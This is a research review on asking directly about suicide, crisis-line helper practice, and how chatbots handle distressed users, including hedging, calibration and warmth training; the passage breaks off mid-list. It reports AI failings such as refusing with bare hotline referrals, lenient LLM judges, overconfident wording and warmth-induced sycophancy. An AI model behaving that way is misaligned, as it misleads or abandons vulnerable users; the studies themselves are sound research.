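There is less evidence that the question itself helps people than the figures from Blades and colleagues might suggest. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* breaks the results down by type of study. The fall in suicidal thoughts appeared when researchers compared the same people before and after the questions. Comparisons with a separate group, which covered 7,398 participants, showed no effect on suicidal thoughts. People who enter a study at a low point often improve anyway, so the before-and-after result could have little to do with the questions. The lower odds of a suicide attempt come from comparisons between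 groups, but from only four samples. The three meta-analyses also probably share many of the same studies, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

The finding seems to hold for children and for repeated questions. Hennefield and colleagues surveyed 192 children with an average age of 10, monthly if they had no history of suicidal thoughts and weekly if they did. According to the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, children who completed more surveys over the year were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. But every child was asked, so the study had no unasked group for comparison. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, patients answered questions on their phones repeatedly for four weeks. There was no general harm, but a few patients gave negative feedback, and people seemed to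 differ in how they responded.

Ethics committees had approved all the studies that Blades and colleagues pooled, and most of them probably had safeguards for participants who became distressed. The results therefore apply to questions from someone who is prepared for a "yes", and apply less to a chatbot that asks about suicide but can do little in response.

Besides being safe, asking about suicide matters because many people don't raise the subject themselves. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) describes a follow-up of 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as non-suicidal. Of these, 52 later said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they rang, but only 27 said they had told the helper. The centres had not assessed any of the 52 for suicide risk, though they were more distressed than the other callers.

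Written messages have the same gap. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used language models to estimate, from people's written answers, how much support they needed. The models did well without a question about suicide, but they particularly missed suicidal thoughts. Adding an explicit question improved the estimates. A chatbot that waits for the user to mention suicide may not detect that the user is suicidal.

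### How to put the question

Researchers know much less about how to ask about suicide than about whether to ask. The subtitle of *How to Ask About Suicide?* calls this a question in need of an empirical answer. A few findings from clinical conversations suggest that asking harshly or too delicately can make the question less effective.

Clinicians have told researchers that some questions in standard risk-assessment tools are blunt and insensitively phrased, and that using them may damage rapport. Young people have described the tools as inflexible. An assessment can also make them feel dismissed if its result doesn't match what they are going through.

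The problem with an overly delicate question can be harder to notice. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* draws on earlier research showing that the way doctors word a question biases the answer. "You're not having any thoughts of suicide, are you?" sounds considerate, but it shows the patient that the doctor is hoping for a "no". A patient who is ashamed or doesn't want to be a nuisance can easily give that answer. "Are you having any thoughts of suicide?" is better because it doesn't discourage a "yes", and the helper can still ask it with sympathy.

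### What helpers did on the calls that went well

Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle carried out the most detailed study of what crisis-line helpers do on calls. For *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), observers silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in the US 1-800-SUICIDE network. They rated the helper's behaviour during each call and the caller's state at the beginning and end. A companion paper related the helper's behaviour to the caller's state for the 1,431 crisis calls.

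When callers changed, it was mostly for the better. By the end of the calls, 52.3% were less confused and more decided about their next steps, 48.7% were less helpless and more resourceful, and 40% were more hopeful. Empathy and respect were associated with improvement, as were two groups of behaviours that the researchers identified statistically. One was a supportive approach with good contact, and the other was collaborative problem-solving, in which helper and caller work out together what to do. Active listening, which consists largely of reflecting back what the caller says and feels, was not significantly related to outcome.

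The last result fits the finding in psychotherapy that empathic reflections on their own barely predict success. Callers may need more than listening, but the result doesn't mean that helpers can skip it, since it would be hard to show empathy or solve a problem jointly without listening first.

The monitors found that helpers on these calls were often warm but much less often direct. Helpers established a good initial rapport on 81% of calls, yet they did not ask about suicide on 723 of the 1,431. Suicidal thoughts came up in 474 calls, and in 46% of those the helper asked nothing about the means. In 159 calls the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had decided how, but the helper asked whether an attempt was already under way in only 30 of them. These results were a large part of why the Lifeline made standards for risk assessment its first priority.

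An older study seems to contradict the result on listening. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle had observers listen to 617 calls from suicidal people to 110 volunteers at two centres, and classified the volunteers' styles as directive or "Rogerian" (client-centred). Depressed mood lifted in only 14% of calls, and the urgency of suicide fell in 27%. Callers' moods improved more with Rogerian volunteers, who also more often reached an agreement with the caller not to attempt suicide.

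The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. In the 1997 study, listening did better than directing the caller, and in the 2007 study, solving problems with the caller did better than listening alone. Neither result favours a helper who tells the caller what to do. The best style may also change during a conversation. *Exploring crisis counsellor helping styles in online crisis counselling* (Kotlarczyk, 2018) coded 100 transcripts of crisis chats, which are typed and so closer to a chatbot conversation. Counsellors' use of active listening and collaborative problem-solving rose and fell over the course of a chat, and some of these patterns were associated with better outcomes. Behaviours that the coders classed as unhelpful were associated with a lack of improvement. With so few transcripts, the findings about timing are tentative.

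Studies that train helpers give somewhat stronger evidence than studies that only observe them. In a 2013 study summarised by Jaycox and colleagues, 17 centres received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training at different times, so monitors could compare trained and untrained counsellors. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors ended up less suicidal, less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. But trained counsellors differed from untrained ones on only 6 of the 23 behaviours the monitors scored. One of the six was staying on the line longer. The training seems to have helped, but it's hard to say which part of it did.

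### What suicidal callers said afterwards

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called one of 12 Lifeline centres in 2020 or 2021. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. Even so, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

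The callers also rated how far the counsellor had connected with them, solved problems with them and attended to their safety. The safety questions included whether the counsellor had helped them talk about suicidal thoughts and find ways to stay safe. All three ratings predicted all three outcomes. With each extra point for connection, the odds that a caller said the call had helped a lot roughly doubled, and the odds of suicidal thoughts since the call fell by about a quarter. With each extra point for problem-solving or for safety, the odds of later suicidal thoughts were 13% lower. These figures don't show that connection mattered most, because its scale had half as many steps, so each point covered a larger share of the scale.

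About half of the callers remembered getting a referral to mental health services, and they did no better on any of the outcomes than the other callers. Counsellors may have given referrals to the callers who were worse off, so this doesn't prove that referrals are useless, but it is a reason to doubt that passing on a phone number is the part of the call that helps. Making a plan with the counsellor for what to do if the suicidal feelings came back was more promising. Of callers who had made one, 76.6% said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59.0% of those who hadn't. Having a plan did not predict whether suicidal thoughts returned.

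These interviews probably make the service look better than it is. Counsellors invited people at the end of the call, which left out anyone who had hung up in anger, and they didn't invite callers who needed emergency services. Grateful callers may also have rated their counsellor highly on everything. The average score for connection was 13.85 out of 15, so there were hardly any low-scoring calls to compare with the high-scoring ones.

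The monitoring studies don't rely on callers' memories, but they have other weaknesses. When two of Jaycox and colleagues' monitors rated the same 18 calls, they agreed 94% of the time on whether past suicide attempts had come up, but only moderately on how much empathy the helper showed. None of the studies that linked helpers' manner to outcomes randomly assigned callers to a warmer or more direct helper, so callers who were already calming down may have made it easier for helpers to be empathic and to agree on a plan.

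Most of the outcomes are also short-term. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) covers 1,085 suicidal callers, 380 of whom were followed up within three weeks. Their hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling after the call, but their intent to die did not, and 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again. A good call seems able to get someone through an immediate crisis, but there is much less evidence about its effects over months.

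Typed conversations can apparently do this too. Gould and colleagues cite surveys in which two-thirds of suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service and nearly 90% of all Crisis Text Line users found the conversation helpful. In both services, nearly half of the suicidal users felt less suicidal by the end. The helpers were trained humans, but they communicated only in writing.

### The order of a crisis conversation

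Joiner and colleagues describe a helper who knows the risk factors well enough to work the questions into the flow of the call. The Lifeline's standards are not a script, but the parts of its guidance fit a natural order, which the table sets out with sample wording.

| What the helper does | For example | What this calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes the caller and listens | "I'm glad you rang. What's been happening?" | Warmth |
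| Asks about suicide | "Are you thinking of suicide?" | Directness |
| Finds out how close the danger is | "Have you done anything to hurt yourself today?" | Directness |
| Looks for what keeps the caller alive | "What has kept you going up to now?" | Warmth, with some directness |
| Works out how to stay safe | "What would help you get through tonight? Who could be with you?" | Joint planning |
| Prepares for the feelings to return, and offers to check in | "What could you do if this comes back next week? May we ring you tomorrow?" | Joint planning and warmth |

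Besides the question about suicide, helpers should ask every caller whether they have thought about it in the past two months and whether they have ever attempted it. They should ask all three questions regardless of the answer to any one of them, unless the caller has already volunteered the information. One reason the guidelines give for asking all three is to build rapport.

A "yes" is the start of the assessment. Joiner and colleagues point out that a wish to die is common among people who ring crisis lines and is a weak sign of immediate risk by itself. Concern rises when the person also has the capability and intention to act on it. Helpers therefore ask about plans, past attempts, intoxication and whether anything has already happened. They also ask about "buffers", such as people nearby, plans for the future and reasons for living. A helper who heard "yes" and immediately read out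 a phone number would know very little about how much danger the caller was in.

Even when the danger is immediate, the helper first tries to get the caller's cooperation. Practice used to vary a lot. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that eight centres studied in the 2000s sent emergency help in only 37.9% of the cases where callers had acted to kill themselves just before ringing, a finding that helped show the need for a clear policy. Gould and Lake later examined 491 reports of calls where the helper judged the risk imminent. Helpers got the caller to collaborate in staying safe on 76.4% of the calls and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6%. Callers who were more engaged with the helper were more likely to get through the danger without emergency services. Warmth helps here because a caller who trusts the helper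 is easier to keep safe.

Samaritans, the best-known helpline in the UK, puts more weight on listening than the Lifeline does and traditionally avoids telling callers what to do. In a survey that Gould and colleagues cite, people who had contacted Samaritans reported feeling less alone, less afraid and more hopeful afterwards. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the Lifeline's emphasis on planning adds anything.

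### How language models' replies compare

Language models handle the warm opening of the sequence well but the questions less well. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which AI replies scored higher for empathy than replies from human peers but contained fewer clarifying questions. It also cites simulated crises in which models wrote empathetically but assessed suicide risk inconsistently, missed indirect signs of it, and suggested coping strategies that lacked key parts of a safety plan.

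In an example from *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), a user wrote about separation and death in metaphors. The model replied warmly, validating these as thoughtful reflections on life, but missed that the user might be talking about their own death. Two human evaluators and a language model used as a judge all rated the reply unsuitable for someone with suicidal thoughts. A single direct question about suicide would have fixed most of the problem, because the model wouldn't have needed to interpret the metaphors correctly.

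Other failures come later in a conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, a past hospital stay or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants judged 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model. As clients disclosed more risk factors, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, the opposite of what clinicians recommend. It also often failed to name the risk the client had just described.

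Each message in this study added one more risk factor, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. They tested only one model, and not one of the strongest. Their checklist covered naming the risk, empathy, encouragement to seek support, specific resources and an invitation to continue. It had no item for asking whether the person was thinking of suicide or had a plan, so a model could have scored full marks without taking the step crisis lines consider essential.

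Goel and colleagues tested eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it gave a referral or disclaimer, such as a bare hotline number, instead of a real answer. Only a few models refused often. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 20.9 to 28.4% of the time, depending on the set of posts, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5 to 18.9% of the time. Most of the others almost never refused. However, replies that engaged with the user often had faults. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, 17.8% to 63.9% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model, and the main fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

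The researchers then tried two ways of improving the replies. One was to give the model labels describing the suicidal content of the post. Refusals fell, but on the Reddit posts the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Gemma-3-27B became more attentive to one set of posts, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These errors included unnecessary advice to escalate and irrelevant or unreliable sources of support.

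The other method was a protocol written with clinicians, which set out how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and help the person towards support. It significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and made refusals rarer in the models that had refused most. With both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9 to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. Evidently, the models needed instructions for how to respond to a suicidal message as well as the ability to recognise one. Like the crisis-line sequence, the protocol combined validation, direct safety checks and practical help, so we can't tell from the result how much the direct questions contributed.

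Goel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-nano, to score the replies. This complicates the scoring because language models have a record of rating replies to suicidal people too generously. The evidence comes from the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a test originally meant for human helpers. According to *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, the test contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, with two possible replies to each. The person taking it rates every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between these ratings and those of expert suicidologists, so lower is better.

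McBain and colleagues gave the test, on which lower scores are better, to three models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about level with counsellors who had a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about level with untrained school staff. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that all three rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did, by 0.61 to 0.86 points on average. The scores average roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points of disagreement for each of the 48 replies, so much of the models' error came from rating replies too favourably.

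The test measures how well a model judges other people's replies, and a model that judges replies well may still write bad ones. In one item, a patient doubts that anybody cares whether they live or die. One reply reflects how isolated the patient feels, and the other asks why they think nobody cares. Neither asks about suicide, so a model could match the experts on this item without showing that it would ask.

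If newer models share this leniency, the share of faulty replies in Goel and colleagues' study could be higher than reported. Leniency is less likely to explain the improvement from the clinicians' protocol, because the same judge scored replies written with and without it and didn't know which were which. But the judge read only single replies, and the people who wrote the posts never saw them. They therefore couldn't answer a safety question, and crisis-line helpers use that answer to decide what to do next.

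## Blunt wording and stated certainty in experiments with chatbot users

Some researchers have had real users try chatbots that differ in little except their wording. Because the researchers assign the wording at random, these experiments test the effect of bluntness more directly than recordings of therapy or crisis calls can. But most of the experiments concern dinner plans, maps and exercise, and hardly any recruited people in distress.

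### Orders and suggestions

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) randomly assigned 158 US adults to chatbots with different manners. Each person imagined two situations, such as having high blood pressure while planning a fast-food dinner, and told the chatbot what they intended to do. The direct chatbot gave orders such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one said it respected the person's choice and asked whether they had considered something lighter.

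People felt angrier with the direct chatbot than with the polite one (an average of 2.45 against 1.73), felt more strongly that its messages threatened their freedom (2.75 against 2.00) and found it less persuasive (2.62 against 3.45). All three were rated on seven-point scales, and the differences are fairly large, at 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. People said they would change their plan after 33% of the polite messages and 11% of the direct ones. One participant wanted to keep watching television just to spite the chatbot, while knowing that it was right. This is reactance, which confrontational counsellors also provoked in drinkers.

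The anger was mild, though, since even the direct chatbot's average was near the bottom of the scale. The researchers didn't select anyone for distress, and the scenarios were hypothetical. People in distress mostly bring up personal matters, and the polite chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness was about half as large for personal matters, such as diet and sleep, as for public ones, such as voting and saving water.

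The experiment also can't separate the effect of bluntness from the effect of giving orders. "That meal has far more salt than your doctor advised" is blunt but leaves the decision to the user, and Cox and colleagues didn't test a message like it. Some of the polite messages also gave a reason for the advice, which the direct ones left out. An earlier study by Carpenter and Pascual, which Cox and colleagues cite, suggests that being given an order may matter more than plain wording. People felt less threatened and complied more when a direct request was followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse than when they heard either a direct request on its own or a polite one.

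Some participants found the polite chatbot bland, scripted or patronising, and a few wanted it to be firmer. *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots* (Bowman, Cooney and colleagues, 2024) reported similar reactions in a setting closer to mental health care. Its 39 participants acted out scenarios in which they recorded their moods with a direct chatbot and two polite ones. The polite chatbot that used personal pronouns seemed caring to many people, but some distrusted it. The impersonal polite one came across as too apologetic, and some found it condescending.

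Cox and colleagues also tested a chatbot that let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "uh". Some participants enjoyed it, and several liked being held accountable. But one felt shamed and said they would probably not eat after reading the message. A reaction like that doesn't show up in the averages, and it could be serious in someone with an eating disorder.

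### Friendly and direct chatbots in longer conversations

A chatbot's friendliness can affect how well people do at a task as well as how they feel about it. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on the map of an imaginary city within eight minutes. A chatbot guided 312 of them in a randomly assigned style, either warm and encouraging or brief and without social niceties. About 76% of those with the friendly chatbot found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct one. Satisfaction was also about 6% higher in the friendly group.

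The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, while the direct one volunteered no clarifications. Some of the 14-point gap may come from this extra help rather than the friendly wording. The researchers report that only women did significantly better with the friendly version, but the difference between women's and men's responses was not significant. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot and did better than either group.

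Derner and colleagues didn't select participants for distress, and they excluded people who reported being neurodivergent. Even in this sample, satisfaction didn't reliably indicate success. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with the conversation but less likely to find the embassy.

A smaller experiment found the opposite preference. In *On the Benefits of Directness in Virtual Characters for Motivational Interviews*, O'Mahony, Ennis and Ross had 25 adults talk aloud with an animated character about exercising more. The direct version received higher average ratings than the warm one on all eight questions. For example, agreement with "I have a good relationship with the agent" averaged 3.42 on a five-point scale for the direct version and 2.85 for the warm one.

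This is weak evidence that people prefer directness. Only the beginning and end of the script differed between versions, and the direct script was slightly shorter, so participants may simply have liked getting to the point sooner. Of the eight differences, only the one about the relationship was statistically significant on its own, and the researchers didn't correct for running many tests. They found a significant preference when they combined the ratings, but they treated 200 ratings from 25 people as independent. The participants came from university mailing lists and the researchers' social circles, and none were selected for distress. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants exercised more afterwards.

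Still, the result is compatible with the reactance Cox and colleagues found, because the character followed a motivational-interviewing script and so gave no orders. A brisk manner may do little harm when a chatbot asks questions, but more when it gives orders.

In a longer study, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted on WhatsApp for six weeks with an activity coach. The coach switched each week between a version told not to be empathetic, a standard version and one with added clinical empathy, which answered remarks such as "I could have done better" with acceptance or appreciation. The study began with 33 people, but the researchers could analyse data from only 13.

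Average step counts, confidence and intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly between versions. Intention and confidence rose faster with the most empathetic coach than with the unempathetic one, but only by about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and the researchers had tested many outcomes.

More people left during the unempathetic weeks. Of the 18 who didn't complete the study, about nine had their last conversation with the unempathetic coach, six with the standard one and three with the most empathetic one. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur roughly one time in five. The pattern is worth testing in a larger trial.

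This is also the only one of these four experiments to report how stressed its participants were. At the start, four of the 13 had high scores on a stress questionnaire and seven had moderate ones. One of the highly stressed participants enjoyed the empathetic version when things were calm but found its reflective questions overwhelming when they weren't. Participants also rated the most empathetic coach somewhat lower for relieving stress, though not significantly. This is weak evidence, but it fits the crisis-line evidence that people under strain may want practical help along with sympathy.

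Many participants didn't notice that the coach's empathy was changing, although a language model rated the unempathetic version as clearly colder. Participants may have paid little attention to sympathy from a fitness coach. Someone who has just disclosed a panic attack would probably notice a lack of sympathy sooner.

### The missing experiments on cold replies

No published experiment appears to have measured how critical or cold chatbot replies affect people with depression, social anxiety or sensitivity to rejection. The closest match is *Towards Affect-Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2025 protocol for a study in which a robot behaves neutrally or rejectingly to provoke social anxiety. The protocol contains no results.

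Ethics explains part of the gap. Shi, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box*, tested how 374 adults responded to a chatbot that encouraged people with depressive symptoms to seek help. To prevent harm, they excluded anyone who had been diagnosed with depression or had sought professional help for it in the past year. Given such caution about an encouraging message, few researchers will want to test an insulting one. As a result, developers have little evidence about how a harsh tone affects the users it is most likely to hurt.

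In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) first made participants feel excluded on social media. Some then talked with a chatbot that said it was sorry this had happened, while others received a bare acknowledgement such as "Thank you for your feedback". The empathetic chatbot appeared to reduce the effect of exclusion on participants' mood. But their hurt was recent and artificial, and the comparison replies were flat rather than critical. The experiment suggests that sympathy helps after a rejection, but it does not show how much harm a second rejection from the chatbot would do.

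In Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues' *Watching AI Think* (2026), people brought real troubles to a chatbot, including guilt about neglected parents and anxiety over finding work. The researchers used the same instructions to generate advice for everyone, but some participants first saw a few lines of the chatbot's supposed "thinking". People who saw lines expressing an intention to be supportive found the chatbot warm and caring, while those who saw no such lines found it less warm and felt it was making little effort. The study measured only impressions, and the researchers didn't recruit people for a clinical condition, but it shows that practical advice can seem indifferent to a troubled person even when it isn't harsh.

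PsyPost's *Criticism from parents can have a bigger impact on depressed adolescents* describes an experiment in which criticism from other people lowered the mood of both depressed and healthy adolescents. Praise raised it in both groups, but less in the depressed one. If chatbot replies have similar effects, a compliment may not make up for a harsh remark to a depressed teenager.

A critical chatbot could also lose one of its main attractions for vulnerable people, which is that they don't expect it to judge them. In interviews for *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, 12 participants (85%) expected to be less anxious with a chatbot than with a human therapist, largely because they wouldn't fear a negative reaction. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a participant with experience of depression said that talking to a chatbot felt safe from judgement. Cold or critical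 wording seems likely to be worse for these users than it was for Cox and colleagues' participants, but nobody knows how much worse.

### What it means for certainty to be calibrated

A blunt reply can express doubt ("No idea. Ask a doctor."), and a gentle one can sound completely sure. How sure a chatbot sounds should match how often it is right, and this match is called calibration.

Suppose a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers. If 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and a user who believes the figure will expect 10 errors and get 40.

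Calibration alone doesn't make the stated certainty useful. Imagine two chatbots that each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right:

- The first says "70% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check.
- The second says "90% sure" 50 times and is right 45 times, then says "50% sure" 50 times and is right 25 times. It is equally well calibrated, and the user knows where most of the errors are.

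A chatbot that adds "but I could be wrong" to everything it says is giving a true warning, but one that doesn't help a worried person decide what to believe.

In conversation, chatbots usually express certainty in words. Language models have tended to use too few hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "possibly" or "it seems". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. It also cites Harsha and colleagues (2023), who found that models' stated confidence averaged 94% however good or bad their explanations were.

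### How hedged and confident wording changes what people do

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A user may distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice because nobody else is awake to ask. Researchers therefore often measure both whether people accept an answer and how much they say they trust it.

By 2024, studies of human and machine communication had established that hedges lower trust and confident wording raises it, even when the answer is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises that work and describes a cleaner test. The researchers randomly gave the same explanations hedged, neutral or confident wording, using words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely". Confident wording appeared on both sound and faulty explanations, so better reasoning couldn't account for its effect. *Humans overrely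 on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people also tend to rely too much on confident models in languages other than English.

Hedges help most when they appear on the answers people should doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the correct answers added hedges only where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%.

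No chatbot has an answer key, so the researchers also let the system choose when to hedge. About 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of those answers fell from 57% to 41%, a smaller drop than for the correct answers it hedged by mistake, which fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong answers it failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The researchers found no statistically significant differences overall with these self-chosen hedges, so the pattern is only suggestive. But once a chatbot hedges some of its answers, users may plausibly assume that the unhedged ones are correct.

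Hedging in the wrong place can harm a distressed user as much as unwarranted confidence can. "It might be a good idea to call an ambulance" is a poor reply to someone who has taken an overdose, because it makes the need for an ambulance sound uncertain when it isn't.

A hedge is also more useful if the person can act on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) extends earlier work by Kim and colleagues on reliance and trust by recording whether people follow links or search for themselves after reading an uncertain answer. Trivia is easy enough to check, but someone who is panicking at night may be unable to check an answer, or may search for symptoms until they are more frightened. Linking to a source is only a partial solution, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly.

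A chatbot can instead explain the source of its uncertainty. *U-Lens* (2026) lists this as one way to put uncertainty into words, alongside hedges and statements of confidence. "I can't tell from a description whether the cut needs stitches, but a pharmacist could tell by looking at it" is more useful to a frightened person than "it may need stitches". However, most of this research uses questions with a right answer that researchers can check. Many of the things distressed people ask about have no such answer, or won't have one for months.

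### Certainty about facts, about the user and about the future

How sure a model can reasonably sound depends on what it is talking about.

| Subject | A model can have grounds to say | A model lacks grounds to say |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Panic attacks can cause chest pain." | "Your chest pain is only panic." |
| The user | "You've described weeks of low mood and poor sleep, which can be signs of depression." | "You are depressed." |
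| The future | "Panic attacks usually pass fairly quickly." | "You'll be fine tomorrow." |

A model has the strongest grounds for certainty about general facts, because doctors and scientists have written about them at length and the model has learned from that writing. It can still get them wrong, but people can check for errors. Problems often start when a model applies a general fact to one person. Panic can cause chest pain, but so can a heart attack, and the model can't examine the user.

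A model has little certain information about a user beyond the words they have written. If 60 of every 100 people who send a certain message have depression, "you are depressed" would be false for 40 of them, while "you may well be depressed" would match the evidence. A diagnosis requires information that a message usually leaves out, such as how long the symptoms have lasted and whether a physical illness could explain them. The model has much better grounds for stating a diagnosis if the user says that a psychiatrist has already made it.

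People may also react differently to chatbot statements about themselves than to statements about others. Shi and colleagues compared chatbot messages about the user's own possible depressive symptoms with messages about other people's. Reactance depended on the combination of whom the message was about, how prone the user was to depression, and whether the chatbot had said that its information came from health professionals. The researchers had reason to expect this because depressed people tend to interpret information about themselves more negatively.

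Much of the hurt in blunt replies comes from unsupported claims about the user. "You're lazy" and "you're being dramatic" are unkind, but they are also guesses about someone's character from a few lines of text, and softer wording wouldn't make them better supported. "You missed the deadline" may be just as unwelcome, but it repeats what the user said.

Claims about the future are the hardest to support, often because they depend on other people's choices. A model can draw only on how things usually go. "This will pass" may be reasonable during a panic attack, but it is riskier with suicidal thoughts, which returned within weeks for many crisis-line callers. Someone who was promised that the thoughts would pass may take their return as proof of being beyond help. "This can ease, and we should plan for it coming back" is more accurate and more practical.

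The same reasoning gives a chatbot good grounds to challenge despair. Someone who writes "it will never get better" is also making a confident forecast. The chatbot can reply flatly that neither of them knows that, without promising recovery.

### A frightened person who wants a definite answer

A woman who has found a lump in her breast might have to wait nine days for her appointment. Unable to sleep, she might write to a chatbot at two in the morning, "Please just tell me it isn't cancer."

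Most breast lumps aren't cancer. Suppose a woman finds a lump, and the chance that it isn't cancer is nine in ten. A chatbot that told every woman in her position "It isn't cancer" would be right nine times out of ten, and most of the women would sleep better. But a woman who did have cancer might cancel her appointment. A calibrated chatbot can't give these women the answer they want, because a 10% chance of cancer is far too high to leave out.

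A reply made up only of hedges would not help her either. "There are many possible causes, and I'm not able to provide a diagnosis" is accurate, but it doesn't comfort her or give her the odds. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, cite a finding from research on robots that may apply here. After a robot made a mistake, people found an explanation alone cold or dismissive, and an explanation combined with emotional acknowledgement worked best.

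She may also be less likely than a calm user to be told the odds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* summarises work by Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. The odds in this case are mostly reassuring, although leaving them out may look like a considerate way to avoid frightening her.

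A better reply might be: "I'm so sorry. It makes sense that you're scared. I can't tell you whether it's cancer, and nobody could from a description. Most breast lumps aren't cancer. You'll know much more after the tests, so please keep the appointment. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?"

This reply is definite about the general fact, the limits of what anyone can know from a message, and what she should do next, and it leaves only the diagnosis open. Advice can often be more certain than the facts behind it, since keeping the appointment is right whether or not the lump is harmless. If she had described crushing chest pain instead, the model could tell her without hedging to call an ambulance, even if the cause was quite uncertain.

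This reply has drawbacks. She asked for one sentence and got six, and she may fixate on the lumps that do turn out to be cancer. Some people would rather have a false "no" and a night's sleep, and nobody seems to have tested which reply leaves frightened users better off a week later. But the false answer comforts her only if she believes the chatbot knows something it doesn't, and it harms the women who most need to see a doctor.

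She may ask again an hour later. The chatbot will have no new evidence by then, so if it said "I'm sure it's fine", it would be deferring to her wish rather than giving a better estimate. Repeating the comfort is reasonable up to a point, but a person who keeps asking may need help with the fear itself, as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do.

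## Whether training for warmth makes a model less truthful

The suggested reply to the woman with a breast lump was both kind and accurate. A model trained to sound kinder may give replies like this less often. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to sound warmer, and all five then gave more wrong answers.

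### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers started from a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They selected 1,617 conversations, balanced across six types of request, including factual questions, advice and creative writing. These contained 3,667 replies. The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping the exact meaning and the facts. As a check, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

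They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: two sizes of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. These versions came out between July and September 2024, at least a year and a half before the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Developers have since changed both their models and their training methods, so the size of the effect in current chatbots could be quite different.

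To measure warmth, the researchers used an old language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a reply's wording would be after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said", and did the same with other pairs, such as a mentor and an examiner. The warmth score is higher when the wording is more likely after the friendly openings relative to the others. Scores climbed steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

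The models then answered questions from four sets:

- TriviaQA tests general knowledge.
- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
- MASK Disinformation tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories.
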